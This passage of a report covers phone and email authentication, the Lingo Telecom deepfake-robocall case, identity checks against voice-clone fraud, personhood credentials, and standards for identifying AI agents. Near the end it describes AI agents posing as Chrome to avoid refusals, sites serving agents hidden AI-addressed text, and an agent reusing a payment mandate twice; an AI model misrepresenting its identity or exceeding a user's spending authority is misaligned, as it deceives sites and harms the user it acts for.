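If robocallers relied heavily on this trick, robocalls should make up a much larger share of unsigned calls than of signed ones. TransNexus' figures for August 2026 allow a rough test. The robocall rate for signed calls is 2.9%, averaging its rates for A, B and C calls weighted by the number of calls in each grade. If its 3.2% rate for all calls includes unsigned ones, the rate for unsigned calls is about 3.5%, only slightly higher. But the 3.2% appears under a heading about signed robocalls, so it may leave out unsigned calls.

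In 2020 the FCC refused to stop carriers from choosing older links because it did not want to interfere with routing while signing was new. It now proposes to ban the practice and is asking how it could prove that a carrier did it on purpose. ZipDX has suggested that any carrier accepting an unsigned call should record who handed it over and whether it came over an older link. The original signature would still be lost, but investigators would know where the unsigned part of the route began.

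### Carriers that vouch for forged numbers

Many spoofed calls are signed, although the calculation at the start of this section assumed that none are. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that forged the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B attestation. If half of all spoofed calls are signed, a carrier that blocks every unsigned call will still let that half through, however many honest callers sign.

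Some of the worst carriers for robocalls give most of their calls an A. In one count by TransNexus, which TransUnion cited to the FCC, the ten carriers it considered the most prolific sources of robocalls had given an A to 89.4% of their calls. The share was 71% in August 2026 but only 27.2% in November 2025, when 71.8% of the ten carriers' calls had a B. The ten carriers can change from month to month, so a single count is weak evidence of how common false attestation is.

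Calls from invalid numbers are better evidence of false attestation, because no customer can have a right to use such a number. TNS reported that in the first half of 2025 some of the largest carriers gave A-level attestation to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while smaller carriers gave it to 57%. False attestation therefore isn't limited to carriers that specialise in robocalls, and some of it is probably due to carelessness.

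Carriers have had little to fear from the industry board that controls access to signing. The board has never permanently removed a carrier for false attestation on its own initiative. It told the FCC that it had contacted some carriers after complaints about improper attestations, and that they had fixed the problem before losing their tokens or in time to get them back.

### The Lingo Telecom case

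On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received 9,581 calls in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Their phones showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden and had nothing to do with the calls.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls from a company called Voice Broadcasting. Voice Broadcasting used equipment from Life Corporation, which has the same owners, and Life passed calls to Lingo Telecom. Lingo put 3,978 of them onto the phone network and gave each one an A-level attestation.

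The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) explains how Lingo arrived at that grade. In July 2021, Life had ticked a box on a one-page form, promising to identify its own customers and verify their right to the numbers they used. Lingo did nothing to check whether Life or its client had the right to use the number on these calls. It first told the FCC that a switch had applied the A by accident, and a month later said the number had been verified through its contract with Life.

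The correct grade was a B, because Lingo knew who its customer was but not whether that customer had a right to the number. Lingo had a partial defence, since the signing standard lists a business agreement as one way to establish that a customer may use another carrier's number, and Life had been Lingo's customer for 16 years. But the FCC replied that a carrier can't meet its duty with a blanket form that leaves all the checking to the customer.

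A correct grade might not have stopped the calls from reaching voters, since carriers deliver large numbers of B-graded and unsigned calls. The FCC argued only that the A grade made other carriers less likely to block the calls or mark them as suspicious.

The FCC proposed a $2 million penalty, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls it had verified. Lingo settled for $1 million in August 2024, according to the FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). The settlement allows Lingo to give an A only to calls from numbers it issued, and requires it to check customers' identities against independent records, according to the law firm Mintz's newsletter, *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). The FCC's 2026 proposals would apply a similar limit on A grades to every carrier. The FCC separately fined Kramer $6 million under the law against caller ID spoofing, not the one that restricts robocalls,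 according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024).

### Shared servers that sign for strangers

Many companies send mail through a service shared with thousands of others. If the service doesn't separate its customers properly, one of them, or an outsider, can send authenticated mail in another customer's name.

In 2024, criminals sent phishing messages in the names of Disney, IBM, Nike, Best Buy and Coca-Cola through the servers of Proofpoint, whose email protection service has 87 of the 100 largest US companies as customers, according to Guardio Labs' *EchoSpoofing*. The messages passed both SPF and DKIM. Dark Reading's *Disney, Nike, IBM Signatures Anchor 3M Fake Emails a Day* explains that one Proofpoint setting accepted mail too freely. If a customer had it switched on, Proofpoint gave forged mail the same signature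 as the customer's real mail. A DMARC policy of "reject" would not have blocked the messages, because they passed the check.

The campaign began in January and averaged three million messages a day, peaking at 14 million in early June, according to TechRadar's *Proofpoint email filter flaw exploited to send out millions of phishing messages*. The text of Dark Reading's article gives the average as three million a week, but its headline matches TechRadar. Proofpoint discovered the abuse in late March and began notifying customers, but the number of forged messages kept rising.

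SPF has a similar weakness that affects far more domains. Czybik and colleagues found that about a third of the domains with an SPF record in 2023 authorised more than 100,000 network addresses to send their mail. Another third authorised fewer than 20, which is probably closer to what most domains need. The long lists usually come from the providers. A company that uses Microsoft's mail service is told to include Microsoft's list, which had 491,520 addresses, and nearly 2.5 million domains did so.

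To test whether attackers could exploit this, the team rented web space from five hosting companies for about €30 in total and sent forged messages to their own mailboxes. At four of the five, they could have sent mail that passed SPF for other customers' domains, 26,095 in all, including those of banks, health insurers and political parties. One host accounted for 24,959 of these, so the total depends heavily on one company's setup. Such mail could also pass DMARC, which needs only SPF or DKIM to succeed for a domain that matches the From address.

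Domain owners are slow to fix even plain mistakes. Two weeks after researchers emailed 111,951 operators whose SPF records contained errors, only 3.3% of the errors were gone. An overly broad list of authorized senders is harder to notice than an error because the owner's mail still arrives normally.

### Genuine identifiers used to deceive

An attacker who can't forge an identifier can use a real one, such as a lookalike domain. Mail from that domain can pass every authentication check, and phishing sites still get valid certificates in the same way, even though HTTPS is nearly universal.

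Criminals can also break into a real account. If a criminal steals the password of a supplier's accountant and emails customers new bank details, the supplier's server signs the message as usual. DKIM shows which domain signed the message but not who wrote it. The FBI's total for business email compromise does not separate hijacked accounts from lookalike domains and forged addresses, so it doesn't show how much of the loss authentication could have prevented.

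On the phone, a fraudster can get a new number. A-graded calls are the least likely to be robocalls, but they are so numerous that they made up about 39% of signed robocalls in August 2026, according to TransNexus. Some of those had a false attestation, and others came from callers who were entitled to use the number. A cloned-voice call from a number the caller is entitled to use passes the check, and a "verified" label may make people more likely to answer it.

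Fraud of this kind will probably grow as forging numbers and domains becomes harder, much as card fraud moved online after shops adopted chips.

### What full coverage would fix

More signing helps only with some of these failures.

| Failure | What would reduce it | Once everyone signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback to the unsigned form | Receivers refusing unsigned traffic | Ends if receivers refuse unsigned traffic, and continues if they don't |
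| Signatures removed on older links | Replacing the links or sending signatures around them | Ends when every link can carry or pass on signatures |
| False attestations | Penalties, and proof of the right to a number | Continues |
| Shared servers that sign for strangers | Stricter settings and shorter SPF lists | Continues |
| Genuine identifiers used to deceive | Checks on the person or company behind the identifier | Continues, and probably grows |

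More coverage can end the two failures that depend on receivers having to accept unsigned traffic. The other three involve a valid signature and could become more damaging as signing spreads. When half of honest calls are unsigned, a signature makes little difference to how a carrier treats a call. Once nearly all are signed and carriers block the rest, a false A-level attestation gets a forged call through a filter that would otherwise have stopped it. Enforcement against signers therefore becomes more important as coverage grows.

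### Tracing calls afterwards

Defenders of call signing reply that a signature is useful even when it doesn't stop a call, because it identifies the carrier that signed. TransNexus told the FCC that a carrier can't later deny a call it signed with its own certificate. That includes a forged call to which the carrier gave an A attestation. The risk of being identified would also explain why a dishonest carrier might prefer to send calls over an older link that drops the signature.

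The New Hampshire case shows how quickly tracing can work. The telephone industry's traceback group had identified Lingo by 31 January, ten days after the calls. On 6 February the FCC told other carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it didn't deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours, and Lingo responded the next day. Lingo named Life as its customer, which led investigators to Kramer, who admitted responsibility. But the FCC does not attribute this to the signatures, and investigators might have found Lingo as quickly by asking each carrier in turn. The primary had also been over for eight days when the group's finding reached the FCC.

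Email can leave a similar trail. In the Proofpoint case, Guardio's researchers became suspicious because all the forged messages came from one family of servers.

Tracing works best if a small number of carriers cause most of the trouble, as ZipDX's analysis suggests, but someone has to act on the result. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting scam calls from SK Teleco after numerous tracebacks had pointed to it. Tracing also does little for victims who have already sent money, particularly if the caller is abroad or used a false name to get the number.

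## Trials of ways to verify that a person is who they claim to be

A fraudster with a legitimately registered number and a cloned voice passes every check on the number, so some methods try to verify the person. These methods can be tested on three cases: a father gets a call in his daughter's voice asking for bail money, a finance clerk joins a video meeting in which a fake executive orders a transfer, and one operator opens 10,000 accounts on a forum, each posing as a different person.

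### Callbacks, code words and approval rules

A father who doubts that a caller is his daughter can hang up and ring her on the number he already has. The network connects him to whoever holds the number he dials, whatever number the earlier call displayed. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) notes that Ofcom recommends this. In the UK, customers of most large banks can dial 159 to reach their own bank, so they don't have to search for its number and risk finding a fraudster's.

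A callback fails if the daughter doesn't answer, and fraudsters prepare for that by saying she has lost her phone. It also fails if a criminal has persuaded her carrier to move her number to another SIM card. The Warwick prototypes, which call back automatically, share this second weakness, since Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't intercept calls. They also check only the displayed number, so a fraudster who calls from a "new phone" would pass.

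A family code word works even when the relative being impersonated can't be reached to confirm the call. The FBI has recommended that families use one since December 2024. But the word is the same every time, so a fraudster could call a daughter in her father's voice, ask for the word, and then use it to impersonate her. Asking a new question each time is safer. In July 2024 a Ferrari manager received calls in the voice of the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The manager asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. That manager was already suspicious, so a family is better protected if it agrees to ask a question whenever a caller brings up money, however convincing the voice.

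Companies can require employees to call an executive's listed number before making any large transfer the executive requests. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video meeting with the chief financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. If Arup had required such a call, the employee would have made that contact before sending the money.

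Someone impersonating a boss can order an employee to skip a verification rule, pleading secrecy or urgency. Companies can prevent this by building the rule into the payment system, so that the bank releases a large transfer only after two people approve it from their own accounts. If each approver had a 50% chance of being fooled and they judged independently, both would approve a fraudulent transfer a quarter of the time. In practice the second approver often relies on the first, so the gain is smaller unless the second separately calls back to confirm the request.

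### Identity checks in messaging and meeting apps

Signal and WhatsApp give every account a key pair and derive a 60-digit code from the keys of the two people in a chat. If a father and daughter compare codes in person, the father knows that later messages and calls in that chat come from her account. A stranger who writes "Hi Dad, this is my new number" starts a new chat in which no codes have been compared.

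Few people compare the security codes that messaging apps provide for checking a contact's identity, and many who try get it wrong. When Svenja Schröder and colleagues tested Signal in 2016, most of their 28 participants failed to compare the codes correctly. The codes also change when someone reinstalls the app, so most warnings about a changed code are harmless. WhatsApp and Apple have since added public logs of keys that phones can check automatically. These logs show that a key belongs to an account, but the user must still know whose account it is.

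Meeting services rely mainly on company logins. Zoom can show that a participant has signed in through their employer's identity system, and Microsoft Teams marks people who join without signing in as unverified. A company could require sign-in for any meeting about payments, and an impersonator would then need the executive's account as well as a copy of their face. Criminals do steal accounts, but requiring a physical security key at login makes this much harder. Executives also often join meetings with outside firms as guests, which remains a problem until both companies accept each other's logins.

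### Sending proof through the sound of a call

Older phone links strip the signature from a call but still carry the sound. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) sends proof of the caller's identity in the sound and needs no internet connection or help from carriers.

A father and daughter set up a shared secret key on their phones beforehand. During the call, the father's phone sends a random number. The daughter's phone combines it with the key to compute a short code and sends the code back. The father's phone does the same calculation and compares the results. A perfect voice clone doesn't help without the key, and a recording of an old call is useless because the random number is new each time.

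The phones exchange these messages by making slight changes to the speech, a technique called audio watermarking, at 25 bits a second. In tests, the receiver read 98% of bits correctly on clean speech and more than 90% under common phone distortions. Only 67% of bit sequences arrived without errors, even on clean speech. Error correction and up to three repeat attempts raised the success rate of the whole check to 99.2% on clean audio and over 95% with distortion. No attacker without the key passed the check.

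A check took 63 seconds on average, enough time to send about 200 bytes at 25 bits a second. The signature and certificates in a signed phone call take up several kilobytes, and sending three kilobytes at that rate would take 16 minutes. The system therefore works only for people who have already exchanged keys. A bank, for example, could give customers a key when they open an account.

Failed checks are a bigger problem than the minute's wait, since a fraudster usually needs longer than a minute to get money sent. Up to one genuine call in 20 may fail the check on a poor line, and the daughter's call will always fail if she rings from a borrowed phone, which is what a fraudster would claim to be doing. A father who has seen several real calls fail may ignore the next failure. Rabhi and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the key and no help inside a phone company.

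### Verified caller names

Caller names on US phones have never been reliable. The caller's carrier registers a name of up to 15 characters in a shared database, and the recipient's carrier pays to look it up. According to Wang and colleagues, a customer can change the name, subject only to basic checks such as its length. A newer standard, Rich Call Data, puts the name inside the call's signed token so that nobody can alter it on the way. It can also include a logo and the reason for calling.

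In October 2025 the FCC proposed that any carrier that shows customers a mark for an A-level attestation must also show a verified name or similar information. The FCC argued in its Federal Register notice (2025) that people may take a tick alone as assurance that a call is not a scam. It also asked whether to require Rich Call Data for all calls on IP networks, and proposed to ban forged US numbers on calls from abroad. In May 2026 the FCC still described the rule on names as a proposal.

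The evidence in the notice is about whether people answer calls, and much of it comes from surveys. In one survey, 73% of people said they would answer a call that showed a name, 76% if it also showed a logo, and 78% if it also gave a reason for the call. TransUnion, which sells branded calling, says customers are up to 105% more likely to answer a branded call. The notice also reports that as many as 88% of business calls go unanswered. Even if branding doubled the 12% that are answered, about three quarters would still go unanswered, so people probably overstate their willingness to answer in surveys.

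A carrier could comply with the proposed rule by no longer showing the tick. Any older link would drop the name along with the token. A fraudster could also register a company with a reassuring name, although checks against business records would slow this down and leave a trail. Verified names are useful against callers who pose as a known bank, but they wouldn't help a father check whether a caller is his daughter, because her ordinary mobile number would have no business name to show.

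### Government wallets and mobile driving licences

A government is better placed than any phone company or meeting service to vouch for a person's legal name. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a phone app that holds state-signed credentials, such as an identity card or a driving licence. When a website asks for a name or proof of age, the user approves the request and the phone sends only those details, along with proof that it holds the matching private key. The website then checks the state's signature.

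By early December 2026 almost every state was going to miss the date. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three of the 27 had delivered. A tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), gives the position in late October:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| App in production, EU notification still pending | Denmark, France, Italy |
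| Public pilot | Austria, Cyprus, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Poland |
| Closed pilot | The other 18 |

Even Denmark's app did not yet have all the functions of the EU wallet. In Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2 December 2026), a senior Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days late, and to introduce it gradually, according to *Frequently asked questions* by BMDS, the responsible ministry.

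Unfinished rules are a likelier cause of the delay than inexperience. Estonians have used digital identity cards for over twenty years, yet Estonia opened its tender for a wallet only in May 2026 and expected to need about a year to sign a contract, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* by RIA, the country's information system authority. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* quotes the EU's cybersecurity agency as saying in early 2026 that the specification was still "work in progress". The Latvian official said that the Commission was still developing certification requirements.

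Public services' websites must accept the wallet from the end of 2026, and those of some private services, such as banks and telecoms companies, from the end of 2027. The wallet is voluntary for users, but people do adopt apps that give access to many services. Poland's existing identity app, for example, has nearly 10 million users.

Mayo (2026), in *29. EUDIW hoists a red flag*, argues that the EU Digital Identity Wallet verifies documents without establishing who is holding the phone. Mayo cites as evidence that the European Commission has only now asked the European Payments Council to write rules for authenticating payments made with the wallet. The usual reply is that the phone requires a PIN or fingerprint before it releases anything. That stops a thief, but not a fraudster who persuades the owner to approve a request.

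A meeting service could ask each participant for a name from their digital identity wallet, and the fake executive couldn't supply the real executive's name that way. EU law also provides for one person's wallet to authenticate another's, which could help the father, but he and his daughter would both need wallets.

More than a dozen US states issue mobile driving licences, and airport security officers accept them at many checkpoints. The international standard for these licences first covered showing one in person, and a specification for showing one to a website followed in 2024. Most experience with them therefore comes from in-person checks, where cloned voices and faces aren't the main threat.

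### Personhood credentials

A forum can stop 10,000 fake accounts without knowing anyone's name if it knows that each account belongs to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only this. An issuer, such as a government or a company, gives each person at most one. The holder can use a different pseudonym on each website, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

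A common way to build this works as follows.

1. A woman proves to the issuer that she is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, for example with her tax number.
2. Her phone creates a secret number and sends the issuer a scrambled version, which the issuer adds to its list of members.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone runs the secret and the forum's name through a one-way calculation. The result is her pseudonym there.
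4. Her phone also produces a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the forum that the pseudonym comes from some secret on the list without revealing which one.

If she tries to open a second account, the same calculation gives the same pseudonym, so the forum rejects the account. If the forum bans her pseudonym, she can't return under a new one. On another site, the calculation gives an unrelated pseudonym.

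Each issuer gives a person only one credential, so someone with credentials from five issuers could open five accounts, but not 10,000, on a forum that accepts all five. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers so that a person who distrusts one can choose another.

People can also sell or lend a credential. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire or requiring holders to verify themselves again periodically, which would make renting thousands of them more expensive but wouldn't prevent it. An AI system can run an account once a person has lent it a credential, so a forum's operators can tell that a person obtained the credential but not who writes the posts.

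The proposal assumes that AI systems can't pass as people offline and can't break strong cryptography. The second assumption needs more scrutiny than it did in 2024. Google is already pushing websites to quickly stop using one common type of key, and issuers would need a way to replace every holder's credential just as fast.

A personhood credential would not help the father or the finance clerk, because the fraudsters who target them are real people, or work for real people, and could hold valid credentials.

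### World ID

World ID is the best-known attempt to issue such credentials worldwide. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and turns the pattern into a code. The system compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled and issues a credential if none matches.

World launched in July 2023 and said in spring 2025 that it had verified about 12 million people, with a goal of a billion. In October 2026 it made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but users still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human, so download figures will overstate how many people have done so (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). The World Foundation raised $52.5 million in July, partly to bring the technology to organisations (PYMNTS, *World Foundation Raises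 $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions*, 2026).

The uniqueness check gets harder as more people enroll. The chance of wrongly turning away a new person is roughly the number of people enrolled multiplied by the chance that two different people's codes match. To keep wrongful refusals to 1% with a billion people enrolled, the chance of a match must be about one in 100 billion. With 12 million enrolled, it could be about 80 times as high.

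Regulators in several countries have objected to World's iris scanning. Kenya suspended it in August 2023, and a Kenyan court ordered the company to delete the data in May 2025. Spain's data protection authority temporarily banned it in March 2024, and Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered a halt that May. Brazil's regulator stopped World from paying people for scans in January 2025, saying payment could undermine free consent.

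World says that the Orb deletes its photographs by default, and that the company splits each code into fragments held by separate organisations, none of which can reconstruct it. World considers the fragments anonymous, but the Bavarian regulator, which supervises the company in the EU, disagreed in December 2024 and ordered it to let people have their data erased.

Letting people delete their data conflicts with the purpose of World's system, which is to give each person only one credential. A banned user who could delete their iris code and enrol again would get a second credential and could rejoin every site as a new user. To prevent this, World must keep something derived from a person's body after that person has asked it not to. An issuer that uses tax numbers has a milder version of the same problem, since it must keep a record of who has already enrolled.

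### How many people have to join

| Method | Cloned relative | False executive | Mass fake accounts | Who must adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callback | Yes, if the relative answers | Yes | No | One person |
| Code word or question | Yes, if both remember | Yes | No | Two people |
| Two-person payment approval | No | Yes, unless both are fooled | No | One company |
| Messaging codes | Within the app | Within the app | No | Two people |
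| Meeting sign-in | No | Yes, unless the account is stolen | No | One company, or both for outside meetings |
| CallShield | Yes, on ordinary calls | Not in meetings | No | Two people with the software |
| Verified caller names | No | No | No | Businesses, carriers and phone makers |
| Government wallet | Only if both have one | If the service asks for it | Yes, if the service requires it | The state, the user and the service |
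| Personhood credential | No | No | Yes, within the limit per issuer | Issuers, services and most honest users |

Two relatives can adopt any of the first few methods immediately and get the full benefit, even if no one else uses them. Economic models of adoption barely apply, because there is no tipping point to reach. The methods are limited by people's memory, habits and willingness to doubt a voice that sounds right.

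Mass fake accounts are a harder problem because the forum must decide what to do with people who have no credential. If it has 100,000 honest users and 30% of them hold a credential, requiring one would shut out 70,000 people. The forum can instead let everyone join and give accounts without a credential less reach, for example by limiting how often they post. This makes each fake account less useful from the start, and the forum can tighten the limits as more honest users get credentials.

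### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Adler and colleagues argue that doing nothing also threatens privacy. If AI-run accounts overwhelm online services, they expect some institutions to require proof of legal identity for everything, and they cite a Chinese proposal to tie online activity to citizens' legal identities. A credential that shows only that its holder is a person would give those institutions a less intrusive option.

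Many of the people making this case have a stake in it. The lead authors include employees of OpenAI and Microsoft, and one from a16z crypto, whose parent firm has invested in World. The paper doesn't endorse any particular system and treats biometrics as optional. Its argument depends on services choosing the private credential over an identity check, but a service that profits from knowing its customers has reason to ask for their names as well.

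Whether a credential protects privacy depends on details that users can't see. In 2024 a group of cryptographers told the European Commission that its planned wallet would attach the same signature each time a person used a credential, so two websites could compare records and recognise that person. States can reduce this tracking by issuing batches of single-use copies. But an issuer that kept a record of the copies could still trace a user with the websites' help, and a credential that allows this doesn't meet Adler's definition of a personhood credential.

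In 2025 civil liberties groups and technologists raised a similar fear about mobile driving licences. Their statement, "No Phone Home", warned against systems that contact the issuer whenever someone shows a licence, because the issuer could then track where people go. A phone can present a licence without contacting the issuer, and states can refuse to build systems that do contact it.

Credentials also exclude people. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, and many others have no smartphone or live far from an Orb. Estonia's wallet is voluntary, as in the rest of the EU, and the country will keep its other forms of digital identity. But people can end up needing a voluntary credential if most shops and employers begin to ask for it.

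An issuer that can refuse or cancel a credential could shut a person out of every service that requires it. Having more issuers weakens that power, but it also lets each person hold more credentials and so run more accounts. Bans become more serious too, because a personhood credential stops both spammers and people banned by mistake from opening a new account, as they can today. A service that uses these credentials therefore needs a working way to appeal.

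## Trials of ways to identify AI agents

A person can lend a personhood credential to an AI agent, so a website may also need to know which agent is visiting and whom it works for. DataDome found that 80% of AI agents identify themselves only by a name in the User-Agent field, the same field that fake Googlebots use, and offer nothing a site could verify.

Other agents control an ordinary browser on the user's own computer and give no name. If the user is already logged in to a shop, the agent's visit looks like the customer's own. A 2025 review of 30 prominent agents found that six used Chrome-like names and addresses that made them look like human visitors. Seven published a stable name and a list of their network addresses, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, signed its requests.

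### What an honest name costs

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how sites respond to the names programs use to identify themselves. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites with the same software and network connection, changing only the name. All the sites served their pages when the program identified itself as Chrome.

| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it |
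|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, which fetches pages for Anthropic's users | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for OpenAI's users | 21.2% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | 26.2% |

Sites seem to object mainly to unverified use of a well-known name, since they refused the unknown bot far less often. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 180 pages that had refused their own program under the name Claude-User and asked Anthropic's real service to fetch them. It retrieved 77%. If that rate held everywhere, about 4% of sites would refuse the real service, compared with 18% for their program. Most of the other pages were ones the service itself declined to fetch, for example because the site's owner had asked AI agents to stay away.

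Anthropic's service got through by using network addresses that the company publishes, so address lists already do much of what signatures are meant to do. But the test covered only one company, and its service also ran different software from the copy, which may account for part of the improvement.

An agent whose operator has no addresses of its own is refused less often if it gives a false name. When the program called itself Chrome, it avoided about 61% of the refusals it had received under AI names. Chen and colleagues note that one vendor has already switched to a generic browser name.

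Sites can also use the name an agent gives to show it different content. One major news publisher sent AI agents a page containing a bank's sponsored text, which it didn't send to ordinary browsers or to a program calling itself Googlebot. Such cases were rare, and only four sites sent AI agents text that addressed AI systems and that browsers didn't receive.

### Buying a ticket with a signed request

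Suppose a woman asks her agent to buy one concert ticket for no more than $80. The agent runs on its operator's servers and visits the ticket site for her.

The IETF has had a general standard for signing web requests, HTTP Message Signatures, since February 2024. Its Web Bot Auth working group is adapting the standard for automated visitors in a draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

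1. The operator publishes a public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs the ticket site's domain name, the time and an expiry time. It also includes, and signs, the web address where the site can find the key.
3. The ticket site fetches the key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the key for later requests.
4. The site can now recognise the operator by its domain, and decide whether to admit, limit or block it.

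The site must store each key together with the address it came from. Otherwise an attacker could get the site to store a key from the attacker's own domain, then sign a request that names the operator's domain. The site would find the key, see that the signature was valid, and attribute the request to the operator.

As with DMARC, a valid signature identifies a domain but doesn't show that its operator is trustworthy. Meunier and Major add that the signature doesn't show whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can start again with a new domain, as a robocaller can with a new number.

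The minimum signature covers the ticket site's domain but not the page or the order. Anyone who sees the request, such as a company that relays it, could attach the signature to a different order on the same site until it expires. The draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for reused signatures. An agent can prevent this misuse by also signing the page's address and a fingerprint of the order, but the draft makes both optional.

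If someone steals the operator's private key, their only remedy is to stop publishing the matching public key. Sites that have saved a copy of the public key will keep accepting the thief's requests until they refresh it.

### Showing whose agent it is

The ticket site can now identify the company that runs the agent, but not the person who sent it or what she allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) argues that a site should be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action it is attempting. The paper proposes building on OAuth, the standard that lets someone give a calendar app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

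The woman could log in to her account on the ticket site and approve a request from the agent to buy one ticket for up to $80 before midnight. The site would give the agent a token recording those limits. The agent would attach the token to the order, and the site would refuse an order for two tickets or one at $95.

Agents often use a person's account as if they were that person, so the service's records show only the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard based on OAuth, recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. If a user later disputed a purchase, the site could see whether the agent had placed the order.

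Signed requests and delegation tokens come from separate efforts that nobody has fully combined. The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page excludes authenticating the agent's user. According to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for agreements between sites and agents, Web Bot Auth still needs a standard format for delegation tokens and a way to express their limits.

Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that a "Hashed User ID" now lets sites tell some users of the same AI agent apart and act against a single account. A ticket site could use it to block a tout without blocking the agent's other users. The ID doesn't show what the account's owner allowed the agent to do.

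### Paying for the ticket

*Provable Authority* (2026) summarises several companies' designs for letting agents pay. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction. If the ticket site raised the price after the woman had signed, the order would no longer match her mandate. The protocol also returns a receipt. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate standard for agent checkout, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop authenticate the agent.

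Visa's protocol and Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, use the same signatures as Web Bot Auth. The two card networks worked with Cloudflare on these protocols in October 2025. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands, according to Rijo's explainer.

An agent could also misuse a mandate by using it twice. If it sends two orders at the same moment with the same $80 mandate, and the payment system checks both before recording either as paid, both go through. *Provable Authority* describes work that makes each mandate single-use, and proposes a system that sets the money aside against the user's limit before any payment starts.

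| Layer | What the ticket site can check | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed request | Which domain vouches for the agent | IETF draft, which some large companies already use |
| Delegation | Whom the agent works for and what she allowed | Login standards can carry this, but no standard format joins it to the signed request |
| Payment | Whether she approved this purchase | Separate schemes from Google, OpenAI with Stripe, Visa and Mastercard |

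### How far the standards have got

The IETF approved the Web Bot Auth group's charter in October 2025, and the group planned to finish its main specifications by April 2026. At a meeting in November 2025, several participants objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem first, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The group did not adopt its first draft until 1 September 2026.

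NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is a draft concept for a project on identifying agents and controlling what they may do. It comes from the NIST centre that builds example systems from commercial products. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November conference talk by one of its writers, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

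Companies started using signatures long before either body had finished. Cloudflare published its proposal on 15 May 2025 and was accepting signatures as proof of a bot's identity by 1 July. That November, its competitor Akamai described checking signatures on its own network (Chokshi, 2025).

### Who signs and who checks

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, but most other large companies sign only some of theirs or do so in a limited way. Google calls its signing experimental, signs only some of its agent's requests, and advises sites to keep checking addresses and treat signatures as an extra (Rijo's explainer). Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and few requests carried a signature by the end of that month, according to Rijo (2026), *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*.

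An Amazon service runs browsers for other companies' agents and signs their requests with Amazon's own key, so a site can tell that a request came through Amazon but not which customer's agent sent it. Signatures on phone calls had the same weakness when small carriers used a vendor's certificate. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

Sites that check signatures are harder to count, because the check usually happens inside a network such as Cloudflare's and leaves no public record. In April 2026, Cloudflare scanned the 200,000 most visited domains for published signing keys (Jesus and Morrison, *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*). But only sites that send out their own agents need to publish keys, and Jesus and Morrison don't report how many the scan found.

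The scan also found little use of related standards. About 4% of sites had stated how AI systems may use their content, and 3.9% could send agents a simplified version of a page. Fewer than 15 sites in the whole scan had published either of two new files that list a site's tools for agents.

### Agents that phone and send email

When an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, it uses an ordinary phone number, and even an A-level attestation doesn't show whether software is speaking. Email that an agent sends from its user's account passes DMARC just as the user's own email would.

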